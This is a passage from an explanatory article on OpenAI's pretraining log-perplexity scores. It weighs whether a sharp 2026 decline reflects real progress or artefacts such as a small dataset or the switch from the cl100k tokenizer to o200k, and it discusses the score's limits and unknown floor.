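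If gw is right, the steep line reflects a period of catching up, and extending it for years would be a mistake. At 0.156 a year, a model would go from 0.76 to 0.68 in about six months, but two years of accumulated ideas can produce a rapid improvement only once. Even a perfect record of the internal frontier would have given little warning of that improvement, because ideas waiting for a successful training run don't raise the score of any existing model.

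The timing doesn't fit perfectly, because Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement to GPT-5.3, whose coding version came out on 5 February, before Spud's reported completion. GPT-4.5 had also shown a year earlier that OpenAI could pretrain a much better model by making it larger. A fitted break can easily be off by several weeks with so few points. Even so, Spud can't be the sole cause of a fall that began before it existed, although it may have accelerated an improvement already under way.

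Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, especially since OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Every model is tested on the same data, so the small dataset doesn't make every comparison random. But it may contain kinds of code that a change in training data happens to help with, so later models could improve more on this dataset than on other code or ordinary text.

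Another possible artefact comes from the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code as a whole equally well.

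For example, suppose cl100k divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and a model's loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If o200k divides the same code into 960 tokens and the total loss is unchanged, the loss per token rises to 910/960, or 0.948. The model appears worse by 0.038, which is more than a year and a half of progress at METR's early rate.

Adding those 0.038 points back to the early decline would raise it from 0.022 to about 0.034 a year. The later decline would then be 4.6 times as fast as the early one, instead of 7.1 times. An uncorrected switch could therefore explain part of the flat stretch before 2026, although the assumed saving of 4% is only an illustration and OpenAI may have corrected for the change. The switch can't explain the fall after February unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, because a constant difference between the old and new tokenizers affects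 all the later scores in the same way.

Mint's *Explained* lists other limits that OpenAI acknowledges. Laboratories use different datasets and training material, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Log-perplexity doesn't correspond to a task that anyone wants done. It also doesn't capture improvements outside pretraining. For example, OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its log-perplexity.

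This omission explains how the score could barely change while capabilities rose. Epoch AI's index began rising faster in April 2024, when reasoning models were about to appear and OpenAI's pretraining scores were flat apart from GPT-4.5. The index then kept rising in a nearly straight line through the months in 2026 when log-perplexity began to fall quickly. So when pretraining progress speeds up or slows down, capabilities don't automatically do the same. The new base models may have offset a slowdown in gains from later training, or their full effect may appear only in products OpenAI hasn't released yet.

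The lowest possible score, or floor, is also unknown. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make choices that the preceding text doesn't determine. If the floor is 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 48% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.30, the same improvement removes 25%. OpenAI expects gains in log-perplexity to slow as models approach the floor, and each remaining gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence. The curve could therefore flatten while the models' capabilities continue to improve, or even improve faster.

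A comparable series from Anthropic would help determine whether its acceleration also began in pretraining. METR had access to Anthropic's pretraining data, and Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, strongly suspects that the unredacted report contains equivalent perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and the other laboratories to publish their scores even if they can't be compared between companies, since one company's scores over time would show whether its pace had changed.
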